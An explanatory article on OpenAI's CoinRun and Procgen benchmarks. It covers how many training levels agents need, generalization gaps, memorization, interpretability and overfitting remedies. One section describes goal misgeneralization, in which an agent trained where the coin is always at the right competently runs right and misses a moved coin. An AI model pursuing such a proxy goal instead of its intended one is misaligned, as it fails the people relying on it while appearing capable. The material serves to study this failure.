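# CoinRun and Procgen experiments on training levels and learned goals

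## What are CoinRun and Procgen, and what can they measure?

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Researchers at OpenAI, an AI company, built it for software players. In December 2019 they released it again as the first of 16 games in a suite called Procgen (short for procedural generation). A program builds the levels in all 16 games, so an experimenter can choose how many levels a software player practises on and what varies from one level to the next.

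*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) varied the number of training levels and measured how well the agents then played new ones. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) varied the position of the coin and observed what the agents went after.

### How the software player learns

OpenAI, in the *Introduction* to its online course, defines reinforcement learning as a way of teaching agents to solve tasks by trial and error. At each timestep the agent, which is the software player, receives an observation (here, a small colour image) and picks an action (a combination of buttons), and the game returns a number, the reward, which is usually zero. Nobody shows the agent how to play. It plays mostly badly at first, and the training procedure adjusts it to collect more reward over an episode,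 which is one attempt at a level.

The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In these experiments it is a neural network that takes in the image and outputs a probability for each possible action. Researchers also call it the actor, to distinguish it from the *critic*, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation. Training uses the critic's estimate to judge the agent's actions. If the agent jumps and things then go better than the critic estimated, the jump gets a positive "advantage" and the training procedure makes jumping more likely in similar situations. If things go worse, jumping becomes less likely. After training, the policy chooses actions without using the critic's estimates.

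Nearly all the CoinRun work uses one particular training method, Proximal Policy Optimization or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO alternates between two phases. First the agent plays for a while with its current policy; then the method makes several passes over the recorded play to improve that policy. The trouble with making several passes over the same recordings is that they can push the policy much too far, so PPO caps what any one round can gain. Write *r* for the new probability of a recorded action divided by its old probability, and *A* for the action's advantage. For each recorded action, PPO tries to increase

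min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

where "clip" forces *r* into the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the policy gave jumping a 30 percent chance, and the jump went well. Raising that chance to 36 percent improves the score. Raising it further gains nothing until the agent has gone back and played some more. The cap matters a lot in practice: on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 with no cap at all.

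PPO raises the probability of actions that were followed by more reward than the critic's estimate. It does this whether the agent was heading for the coin or just moving to the right, because nothing in the algorithm refers to a coin or to any purpose the designers had in mind.

### One level of CoinRun

The character starts at the far left of the level, and the coin is at the far right. Stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms lie between them. The character dies immediately if it touches a saw or an enemy or falls into a chasm. The episode ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps. OpenAI put the average episode at about 100 timesteps in its blog post about the game, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*.

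The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. In the Procgen version, the coin is worth 10 points, with no reward for partial progress and no penalty for dying.

The agent receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character, which shows the surroundings rather than the whole level. So in a long level the coin is out of view at the start, and the agent has to make its way right for some time before there is any coin to look at. (The original CoinRun also painted the character's speed into a corner of the image. The Procgen version leaves this out, which makes the game considerably harder, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.)

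The program builds each level from a whole number called the level seed, which determines every choice that would otherwise be random. The same seed therefore always gives exactly the same level. In the original CoinRun, the program first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2³² possible seeds, a little over four billion, so an experimenter who draws seeds at random will rarely draw the same one twice.

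This makes it easy to say exactly which levels an agent has trained on. Procgen takes two numbers, the lowest seed and the number of levels. Together these fully specify the set of levels that can occur, according to its documentation page, PyPI's *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*. With a lowest seed of 0 and 500 levels, the agent sees only levels 0 to 499, repeatedly. Every seed from 500 upwards then gives a level the agent has not seen.

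### The other fifteen games

A result from CoinRun alone might come from some quirk of that game. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) therefore introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with a common format, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. In Heist, the player finds coloured keys and opens locks to reach a gem. In BigFish, a fish grows by eating smaller fish. The games look different and call for different skills, but all of them produce 64-by-64 colour images and accept the same 15 actions (some of which do nothing in some games), so researchers can run the same network with the same training settings on all of them. A standard training run lasts 200 million timesteps, which took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

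Raw scores mean different things in different games, so Cobbe and colleagues also set a floor and a ceiling for each game and used them to rescale the scores. They found the floor by training a policy with its observations masked out. In CoinRun, this blind policy still averaged 5 points out of 10. Since a level gives either 10 points or none, the policy must have collected the coin in about half of all levels, presumably by holding right and jumping a lot. A CoinRun score of 5 therefore shows no visual skill, and the rescaled score is (score − 5) / (10 − 5), so 8 points become 0.6. The blind policy's result also means that an agent can score fairly well in CoinRun without taking the coin into account, as long as the coin stays in its usual place.

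### Testing on levels the agent has not met

Before CoinRun, researchers mostly scored an agent on the same game levels it had trained on. They usually used the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of old Atari games in which the agent passes through nearly identical situations again and again. A high score there could mean that the agent had learned to dodge enemies and time its jumps, or that it had more or less memorized which buttons to press at which moment. OpenAI compared scoring agents on their training levels to testing on the training set in supervised learning, which is widely considered a mistake.

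An agent can play well in training by memorizing levels instead of learning a general skill. Cobbe and colleagues tested for this in the Procgen paper by imitating the Atari arrangement. They trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, where every episode began on the first level, success led to the next, and any failure ended the episode. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the levels, the scores collapsed. The agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, and nobody could have known this from the training scores.

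One remedy is to keep some levels back for testing. An earlier OpenAI benchmark had done so with *Sonic the Hedgehog*, but that game has a limited number of levels, agents generalized poorly from the few available for training, and progress was hard to measure. With a level generator the supply never runs out. The experimenter trains the agent on one set of seeds, tests it on seeds outside that set, and makes no further adjustment to the network in between. The *generalization gap* is the difference between the two results:

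generalization gap = performance on training levels − performance on unseen levels from the same generator

An agent that collected the coin in 95 percent of its training levels and 70 percent of unseen ones would have a gap of 25 percentage points. A large gap is a sign of overfitting, meaning that the agent relies on details specific to its training levels. In CoinRun, the gap shrinks as the number of training levels grows and nearly disappears when there are enough of them.

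### Testing on levels the generator would not produce

A generalization gap of zero means the agent plays new levels as well as the ones it trained on. But the same generator makes all of these levels, and it always puts the coin at the far right. An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the right-hand end will therefore play them equally well, and testing on more levels from this generator would not tell them apart.

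To tell them apart, researchers have to change the generator. Langosco and colleagues did this by placing the coin at a random reachable spot (called a *moved-coin level* here). They trained agents on ordinary levels and then tested them on moved-coin levels. New seeds from the original generator also produce levels the agent has not seen, but they test only whether its skill carries over to new layouts, while a changed generator can also test what the agent uses that skill for.

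The *intended goal* is what the reward function rewards, which in CoinRun is reaching the coin. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that earns the same or nearly the same reward in training, such as running to the right. Suppose three agents play a moved-coin level that has a saw near the start, then a chasm, then a pacing enemy, and a wall at the far right. The coin lies on a ledge above the path, just after the chasm.

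- Agent A jumps the saw and the chasm, climbs on to the ledge and takes the coin. It earns 10 points. Its behaviour fits the intended goal.
- Agent B jumps the saw and the chasm just as neatly, runs along underneath the ledge, gets past the enemy and arrives at the wall. It earns 0 points. This is *goal misgeneralization*: the agent acts competently in a new situation, but towards a proxy goal, and so it misses the intended one.
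- Agent C runs into the saw, and also earns 0 points. This is a *capability failure*: the agent acts incompetently in a new situation, and dies or gets stuck.

B and C get the same reward, so the score alone cannot distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues therefore recorded whether the agent died or got stuck on the way, or reached the end of the level without the coin. Moving the coin does not always distinguish A from B either. If the coin had been on the ground in the middle of the path, B would have run into it and earned the 10 points by accident. The test needs a *distinguishing level*, where pursuing the proxy goal reduces the reward.

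Not every change to the game tests an agent's goal. In the slides for their conference talk, which has the same title as the paper, Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave changed image contrast as an example of a capability failure in CoinRun. The coin is in its usual place, but the agent can't play because the picture no longer resembles anything from training. A test for goal misgeneralization has to leave the agent's skills usable and make the two goals lead to different behavior.

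Is "goal" the right word for whatever is going on inside agent B? One could object that B is simply a bundle of reflexes, one of which is "go right". The formal definition in Langosco and colleagues is an attempt to meet this worry without looking inside the network. It weighs up two explanations of the path an agent took:

- as the pursuit of some goal: add up, over all candidate reward functions, how plausible each one is beforehand times how probable it makes the path;
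- as the output of a fixed rule for reacting to observations, with no goal involved: add up the same product over all candidate rules.

If the test reward is low and the first total is on average larger than the second, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. The researchers tried this on scripted paths through a small grid. A path that led neatly to the target's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path that wandered at random had a probability of about 0.07. For a game like CoinRun, the sums are far too large to compute, and it is hard to say which reward functions should count as plausible. So in CoinRun, saying that an agent "has" the goal of running right means that it reliably and skilfully ends up at the right-hand end, even when this means missing the coin.

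Agent B's failure also differs from one caused by a badly written reward function, although people often treat the two problems as one. When designers reward the wrong thing, the agent does something unwanted and scores well, whereas agent B scores nothing in the test. CoinRun's reward function rewards exactly what its designers intended, in both training and the test, but in every training level, running right also earned agent B the reward.

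## How many training levels does an agent need to cope with new ones?

In the original CoinRun, the better of two networks needed about 4,000 training levels before it played new levels nearly as well as familiar ones. The weaker network needed about 16,000, and in a maze game even the better one needed about 64,000. These results date from 2018 to 2020 and come from small networks that learned each game from scratch. The standard tests that followed use only 500 or 200 training levels, and on the 200-level test, agents from 2025 and 2026 still average less than half of the available score.

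### The CoinRun experiment

In the CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents that differed only in their training levels. Eight had fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth had an unbounded set, with a random seed for every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million timesteps. The researchers then stopped all learning and tested each agent for 10,000 episodes on its training levels and 10,000 on new ones. They ran the experiment five times, generating new training sets each time, so the results don't depend on a single draw of levels.

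Every agent trained for 256 million timesteps, so agents with fewer levels repeated each one more often. The ninth agent went through about two million levels in that time. If the others played roughly as many episodes, the agent with 100 levels played each of them about 20,000 times, and the agent with 16,000 levels played each of them about 125 times.

The researchers did all this with two networks. The Nature network, named after the journal that published it, is small, and researchers often use it for Atari games. Its three convolutional layers scan the image for local patterns. The IMPALA network is deeper. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agents collected the coin, and the gap in percentage points (calculated from the unrounded scores).

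| Training levels | Nature: training | Nature: new | Nature: gap | IMPALA: training | IMPALA: new | IMPALA: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
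| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 2.7 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 0.6 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks played those levels almost perfectly but collected the coin in only two thirds of the new ones. Even that result probably overstates how well they cope with new levels, because in the later Procgen version, a policy that could not see the screen got the coin in about half of all levels. The two versions differ enough that this comparison is loose.

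After training on 500 levels, the IMPALA agent failed fewer than 1 in 100 of them but about 1 in 5 new ones, even though the new levels came from the same generator and differed only in their seeds. Someone who saw only the training score would have thought the agent had nearly finished learning CoinRun.

The gap between training scores and scores on new levels narrowed for different reasons in the two networks. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 8,000, IMPALA's score on new levels rose by 31 points, while its training score fell by about one. The Nature network's score on new levels rose by only 17 points, and its training score fell by more than 10, so over a third of its narrowing came from getting worse at its training levels. The gap alone can therefore mislead. The Nature agent trained on 16,000 levels and the IMPALA agent trained on 4,000 have similar gaps, 1.7 and 1.8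 points, but the first collected the coin in 88 percent of new levels and the second in 96 percent.

Overfitting declines gradually as training levels are added, so the number an agent needs depends on how large a gap between its scores on training levels and new ones is acceptable. IMPALA's gap falls below two points at 4,000 levels, and the Nature network's at 16,000. A stricter threshold would not mean much for IMPALA, because its scores on new levels varied between repeats by roughly half a point to a point at the larger set sizes. Even with an unbounded supply of levels, the Nature agent missed the coin in a tenth of them, so by then the limit was the network or the length of training.

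Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, found the same trend in a smaller CoinRun experiment. They trained agents for 100 million timesteps on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on 20 new ones. Although the test set was small, scores on it rose with the number of training levels. They then let the agents practise on each new level for two million timesteps. Agents trained on more levels again did better, and the pretrained agents clearly did better than agents that started the new level from scratch.

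### Mazes and scattered coins

In CoinRun, the path to the reward always runs from left to right. Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on two games where it doesn't. Both games require the agent to remember where it has been, so the researchers gave the IMPALA network an LSTM, which carries information from one timestep to the next. They ran each of these experiments three times.

In the first game, RandomMazes, the agent has 500 timesteps to find the goal in a square maze. The mazes range from 3 to 25 cells across, and the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. With 1,000 training mazes, it solved 92 percent of those and 68 percent of new ones. With 16,000, it solved 99.2 percent and 87.5 percent, a gap of 11.7 points, whereas CoinRun's gap had nearly disappeared with that many training levels. The RandomMazes gap fell to 5.6 points at 32,000 mazes, 0.9 at 64,000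 and zero at 128,000.

By the two-point line, the maze agent needed sixteen times as many levels as the CoinRun agent. The game may not account for the whole difference, since the maze agent also had a different network. Cobbe and colleagues wondered whether another kind of memory would generalize better than an LSTM.

The second game, CoinRun-Platforms, looks like CoinRun but has several coins scattered at random over the platforms of a larger level. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The agent has to explore and sometimes backtrack, rather than just run right. The game is much harder, and the researchers trained each agent for two billion timesteps. The table gives average scores in points.

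| Training levels | Training | New | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 11.8 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 0.1 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Unbounded | 16.0 | 15.9 | 0.1 |

Training scores fall from 14.0 to 10.4 as the set grows to 1,600 levels, as one would expect if the agent has more and more to memorize. With still more levels, they rise again and end up higher than they began. This rise is odd because in supervised learning, a larger training set usually lowers the training score. Cobbe and colleagues attribute it to the mix of easy and hard levels, which they say works as a kind of curriculum.

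The gap had practically closed at 6,400 levels, but the score on new levels went on climbing, from 11.4 there to 15.2 at 409,600. So it takes about 6,400 levels to make an agent play new levels as well as old ones, and far more before extra levels stop improving its play. (None of these agents had finished learning. With unlimited levels and about six billion timesteps, the average score reached 20, so the lower rows might look different after longer training.)

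### From three games to sixteen

In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues plotted the same kind of curve for all 16 Procgen games. They trained agents for 200 million timesteps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and repeated each run four times. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted the small sets. Closing the gap took up to 10,000 levels, depending on the game. The odd rise in training scores seen in CoinRun-Platforms also appeared in many of these games.

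Ten thousand levels is far fewer than the 64,000 of RandomMazes, even though Procgen's own Maze game builds mazes with the same algorithm and in the same range of sizes. A likely reason is that the Procgen agent normally sees the whole maze at once, so it can plan a route from a single image, while the RandomMazes agent has to piece the maze together from small views.

In the fixed-sequence experiment, the agents' scores collapsed once the levels came in a random order. The agents had rarely got past the twentieth level, so they had effectively trained on about twenty levels at most, far fewer than in any of these curves. They had also seen the first few levels far more often than the rest. Their collapse is an extreme case of the result in the 100-level row of the CoinRun table, and it happened even though Cobbe and colleagues used the easy version of the games.

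An agent trained on a single level can fail even on that level. For eight of the games, including CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues picked one hard level and trained agents only on it. After 200 million timesteps, the average score was 0 in all eight. An agent acting at random almost never gets a reward on these levels, so PPO had no successes to learn from.

### The 500-level and 200-level tests

Drawing a full curve for every new training method is impractical. At about 24 hours per run, training on sixteen games with four repeats each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for just one training set size. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommended a standard test that needs less computing time, in which an agent trains on 500 levels of each game at the hard setting and is then scored on new levels.

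Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels because it is near the point where "generalization begins to take effect". In the older CoinRun results, 100 training levels were too few to show which network was better, because the Nature and IMPALA agents did equally well on new levels. With 500 levels they were nearly ten points apart. The difference was largest at 4,000 levels, at more than 17 points, so 500 is not the most revealing size for comparing these two. When Cobbe and colleagues ran the 500-level test on all 16 games, they saw a lot of overfitting in most of them. In some games the gap between scores on training levels and new levels was fairly small, but only because the agents played badly on both.

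Cobbe and colleagues recommended a second version for researchers with less computing power, with 200 levels at the easy setting and 25 million timesteps, which takes about three hours per run. "Easy" describes the whole range of levels that the generator produces, and single levels still vary widely in difficulty. They give no separate reason for the number 200. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) describes this smaller version as frequently used.

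Both tests are designed to give the agent too few levels. A low score shows that a training method copes poorly with that shortage, but the same method might still succeed with 10,000 levels.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The PPO agents of the Procgen paper average 0.33 on the 200-level test, on the scale where 0 is a blind policy's score and 1 is roughly the best possible. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 0.40 for a new agent in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*. The agent uses deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much reward each action will bring and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Results vary widely between games, as the raw scores on new levels show for a few of them.

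| Game | Blind policy | Approximate maximum | PPO | New Q-learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5 | 10 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| StarPilot | 2.5 | 64 | 25.0 | 54.9 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 19 | 2.2 | 16.0 |
| BigFish | 1 | 40 | 3.0 | 18.1 |
| Maze | 5 | 10 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The new agent beats PPO in nine of the 16 games, some by a huge margin. In CoinRun it does much worse and barely improves on a policy that gets no visual input. Chen and colleagues find the largest gains in games with frequent rewards, and say that games with rare rewards and long routes, such as Maze and Heist, remain hard.

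The size of the new agent's lead in the average also depends on how negative scores are counted. In Maze and Heist the new agent scores below the blind policy, so its rescaled scores there are negative. With negative scores included, the average of all 16 rescaled scores is 0.34 for the new agent and 0.33 for PPO. The new agent reaches 0.40 only if negative scores count as 0, which also raises PPO to 0.34. So on this test, the higher 2026 average comes from large gains in a few games, which do not include CoinRun.

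Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also report 0.40, for an agent called HYPER++ that represents what it sees in a curved space with more room for branching possibilities. A comparable agent with an ordinary flat space scored 0.35. They calculate these scores differently from the earlier 0.40. They average only the middle half of the scores, which keeps a few very good or very bad games from dominating the result, and they set the zero of their scale at random play instead of blind play. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured random play in eight games and found that it scored below the blind policy in most of them. In CoinRun, random play scored 3.3 points and the blind policy scored 5. The same performance therefore tends to get a higher number on Klein and colleagues' scale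 than on the original one.

Keshari's own complaint is about the gap. He argues that a gap means little until one knows how an agent that presses buttons at random would score on the same levels. His CoinRun agents, which trained on 200 levels for 8 million timesteps, had a gap of 0.02 points, which looks like perfect generalization. They scored 5.7 out of 10 on new levels, better than random play but only slightly better than blind play. They simply hadn't learned enough about their training levels to overfit them. (These agents are weaker than the usual ones. Eight million timesteps is a third of the standard amount, and Keshari also left out a standard step that rescales the rewards.)

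Test scores also depend on how the agent picks its actions. It can draw them at random according to the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, a game about digging for diamonds, Keshari's trained agents averaged 5.9 points on new levels when they drew their actions and 0.6 when they always took the most probable one. Random play got 1.2. He also checked the published code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven of them test on new levels, and all eleven have PPO-style agents draw their actions, though nine don't explicitly choose this in the code that runs the test. The published PPO scores are therefore roughly comparable in this respect, though largely by accident.

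In Heist, Keshari's agents scored higher on their 200 training levels after longer training, but barely improved on new ones. After 8 million timesteps, they averaged 4.4 points on the training levels and 2.9 on new levels. After 25 million, they averaged 6.9 and 3.0, while random play scored 3.2 on the new levels. The longer runs also used more copies of the game in parallel, so extra practice may not be the only cause of the higher training score. The agents had clearly learned something about their training levels, but they did no better than chance on new ones. The same change did help in StarPilot, a shooting game, where the score on new levels rose from about 18 to about 28 points.

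## Why does the gap shrink as levels are added, and what else shrinks it?

With few training levels, an agent can get its reward by recognizing each level and repeating what worked there. With thousands of levels, a trick that works in only one of them rarely helps, while a rule such as "jump when a saw is close" works in most episodes, so training favours the rule. Larger networks, several standard remedies for overfitting, random actions and choosing more carefully which levels to repeat also raise scores on new levels. But these methods do not change what is the same in every level, such as the coin's position at the far right.

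### Recognizing levels instead of learning the game

In every Procgen game, the same actions in the same level always have the same result, as Cobbe and colleagues note in the Procgen paper. So a CoinRun agent can succeed by learning what a saw looks like and when to jump, or by memorizing that in the level that starts with a green hill, it should jump after the second box. PPO reinforces both equally, since both lead to the coin.

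The more training levels there are, the less often each one comes up, so the agent gets less practice at anything that works only in that level. But it still practises the rule about saws whenever there is a saw.

*How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small grid in which the agent sees only the squares next to it. Pale green squares lead to the goal in every level, but one training level also has a shortcut. An agent that recognises this level from its opening view can do well by taking the shortcut. If a new level has the same opening view, the agent mistakes it for the old one and follows a route that no longer works. An agent that had learned to follow the green squares would reach the goal.

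The critic adds to the problem because it usually shares much of its network with the policy. Two levels can look almost identical at the start even though one is short and easy and the other is long and full of saws. The critic can estimate the reward correctly in both only if the network detects a difference between them, and the policy can then use that difference to memorize the levels.

This seems to happen in CoinRun. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines a network trained on only 100 levels. Its critic's estimate rose smoothly during an episode, which suggests that the network had memorized how many timesteps were left. The features it used for this responded to irrelevant background objects.

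There is also a mathematical reason why adding levels should help. Garcin and colleagues use a bound from earlier work:

generalization gap ≤ √(2 × *D*² × *I* / *N*)

*N* is the number of training levels, *I* is the amount of information the policy carries about which level it is in, and *D* is twice the largest expected reward. In the worst case, the policy can identify every training level with certainty, and *I* is the natural logarithm of *N* if the levels come up equally often. With a reward of 1 for the coin, *D* is 2, and the bound is 61 percentage points for 100 levels, 13 for 4,000 and 7 for 16,000. The IMPALA network's actual gaps in CoinRun were about 33, 1.8 and 0.3 points, so the bound is very loose. It still shows why memorization does less damage in a large set, because doubling the number of levels adds only one bit to the information needed to tell them apart but doubles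 the *N* that divides that information.

Garcin and colleagues also estimated *I* in real agents by testing how well one could guess the level from the network's internal state. Across the 16 Procgen games and all the training methods they compared, agents with more information about the level tended to have larger gaps. This is only a correlation, but the memorization account predicts it.

### Why training scores can rise with more levels

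Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training scores on the larger sets to an "implicit curriculum", in which easy levels prepare the agent for hard ones even though nobody has ordered them by difficulty.

PPO can learn from a level only if the agent sometimes gets a reward there, which at first happens mostly in easy levels. If the agent learns to time its jumps in those, it will occasionally succeed in a harder level too and can start learning from it. A memorized route through an easy level doesn't help in other levels. A larger training set makes the agent more likely to learn skills that carry over between levels, so it can start learning from more of the hard training levels.

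The agents that trained on a single hard level and never scored a point fit this account, since they had no easy levels to start from. Cobbe and colleagues offer the curriculum as an explanation of the curves, but they did not test it separately.

### What a small training set leaves unknown

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that a shortage of levels causes a further problem in reinforcement learning that ordinary image classification doesn't have. They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. The robot can learn to read the training zoos' maps perfectly, so training teaches it to use the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map more than 5 percent of the time, which would make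 looking through the windows the better choice.

A task is *partially observed* if the agent's observations leave out something it needs to know. The robot's task is partially observed, even though the map shows exactly where the otters are, because the training zoos don't settle how to read every possible map. The robot doesn't know which of the environments consistent with its training is the real one. It could know which zoo it is standing in and still not know this, just as a CoinRun agent could know that it is in a new level and still be unsure how such levels work. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an "epistemic POMDP", where POMDP is the standard abbreviation for a partially observed decision problem. They prove that, if the agent's initial beliefs about possible environments are right, the best policy for this problem also has the highest expected score in new situations.

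That policy can look quite unlike the best policy for the training levels. Suppose an agent has to name the item of clothing in a photo. A correct answer ends the episode, a wrong one costs a point, and the agent gets up to 20 guesses. From what it learned in training, a new photo has a 60 percent chance of showing a shirt, 30 percent a coat and 10 percent a dress. Compare three ways of guessing:

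- **Say "shirt" every time.** This is right at once in 60 percent of cases and wrong 20 times in the other 40 percent, for an average of −8 points.
- **Say "shirt", and if that is wrong, guess at random among all three.** The random guessing takes two more wrong answers on average, so the result is 0.4 × −3, or −1.2 points.
- **Say "shirt", then "coat", then "dress".** This costs one point if it's a coat and two if it's a dress, for an average of −0.5 points.

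An agent that has memorized the training photos gets each one right on the first guess and scores 0, whether it would respond to a mistake by repeating its answer, guessing randomly or working by elimination. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer elimination over repetition. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with 10 kinds of clothing and 10,000 training photos. On new photos, their deep Q-learning agent kept repeating its wrong answers and did worse than agents that guessed randomly after a mistake or worked by elimination, even though all three did equally well in training.

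An agent often gets a second chance in a game too, for example when it walks into a wall and could try another direction. An agent that always takes the same action in the same situation wastes these chances. This may partly explain why Keshari's Miner agents did so much better on new levels when they drew their actions at random.

Training on more levels reduces the uncertainty. For example, once a robot has trained in enough zoos, only one way of reading their maps remains plausible, and the robot can safely rely on it.

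Ghosh and colleagues' method for small training sets, LEEP, trains four policies on different but overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes them for disagreeing. The combined policy gives some weight to any action that at least one of the four is likely to take. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and did about as well in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO got worse on new levels as training went on and ended up below its untrained starting point. LEEP avoided this decline. Ghosh and colleagues chose these four games because earlier work found large gaps in them, so the benefit may well be smaller in other games.

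### What CoinRun networks learn to detect

If more levels push a network towards general rules, its internal features should change too. Hilton and colleagues tested this in the original CoinRun. They trained an agent on an unlimited supply of levels for about two billion timesteps, until it failed only about 1 level in 200. Then they calculated how much each part of one layer contributed to the critic's estimate and grouped these contributions into a few features. Several features matched things a person would recognize, such as coins, saws or enemies moving left.

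To check that the agent used these features, they edited the network so that it could no longer use the saw feature. Deaths from saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels, while other failures hardly changed. But when they made saws invisible to the unedited agent, it died from them in 32 percent of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting saws that the researchers had not found.

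Next they trained networks on 100 to 100,000 levels, two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers independently rated how interpretable eight features in each network were. They judged how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of object and how much sense its effect on the critic's estimate made. A background object, for instance, shouldn't change the estimate. For each number of levels, the table shows the two networks' average score on new levels and the average of the four ratings.

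| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features rated interpretable (%) | Lowest and highest rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 84 | 70–96 |

All the networks completed more than 99 percent of their training levels, so training scores did not reflect the difference. Interpretable features became common at about the point where the agents began to do well on new levels.

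The ratings are rough. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher rated 53 percent of the features interpretable and the other rated 9 percent interpretable. The researchers did not see how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess it from the critic's estimates, which rose more smoothly in networks that had memorized their levels. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. Hilton and colleagues call the results "primarily illustrative".

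From these results they propose a *diversity hypothesis*: a network tends to develop interpretable features for the aspects of its task that vary enough in training, and only for those. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features detected objects. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the features in the early layers seemed to be memorized combinations of colours. Its overall rules are simple and fixed, and the features in the later layers were hard to interpret.

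Variety alone isn't enough, because a feature also has to be useful for the task. Hilton and colleagues tried to increase visual variety with randomly generated artwork and noise, but the low-level features didn't become any clearer. They suspect the agent could still rely on visual shortcuts, such as looking for a few telltale pixels. They consider the hypothesis "highly unproven".

### What helps when the number of levels is fixed

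Larger networks generalize better, though one might expect them to have more room to memorize levels. In CoinRun with 500 training levels, a version of IMPALA with five blocks of layers instead of three and twice as many channels per layer beat the standard version on new levels. Beyond that size, Cobbe and colleagues saw diminishing returns. In the Procgen paper, they made the layers two and four times as wide, giving the networks roughly four and sixteen times as many adjustable numbers (weights). The small Nature network learned almost nothing. On average over the 16 games, the wider networks learned faster and did better on new levels, though some games benefited much more than others.

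Hilton and colleagues' network still completed over 99 percent of its training levels when there were 100,000 of them, so it can't be true that networks learn general rules only when they run out of room for memorized ones. A better explanation is that training reinforces general rules more often, and that larger networks are better at finding them.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried several standard remedies for overfitting on 500 CoinRun levels, using the ordinary IMPALA network:

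- An L2 penalty adds a cost for large weights, which discourages the network from fitting individual cases too closely. It clearly reduced the gap, and a penalty of 0.0001 worked best.
- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training, so the network can't depend too much on any one of them. The best share was 10 percent. It helped less than the L2 penalty.
- Image augmentation alters what the agent sees. Cobbe and colleagues covered parts of each image with rectangles of random sizes and colours, which makes it harder to recognize a level from one detail.
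- Batch normalization rescales the signals inside the network according to their average and spread in the current batch of training images. The scale then depends on which images happen to be in the batch, which adds some noise. It gave a significant boost.

Combining the L2 penalty, augmentation and batch normalization worked only slightly better than using one of them. Cobbe and colleagues take this as a sign that the three address similar causes of overfitting.

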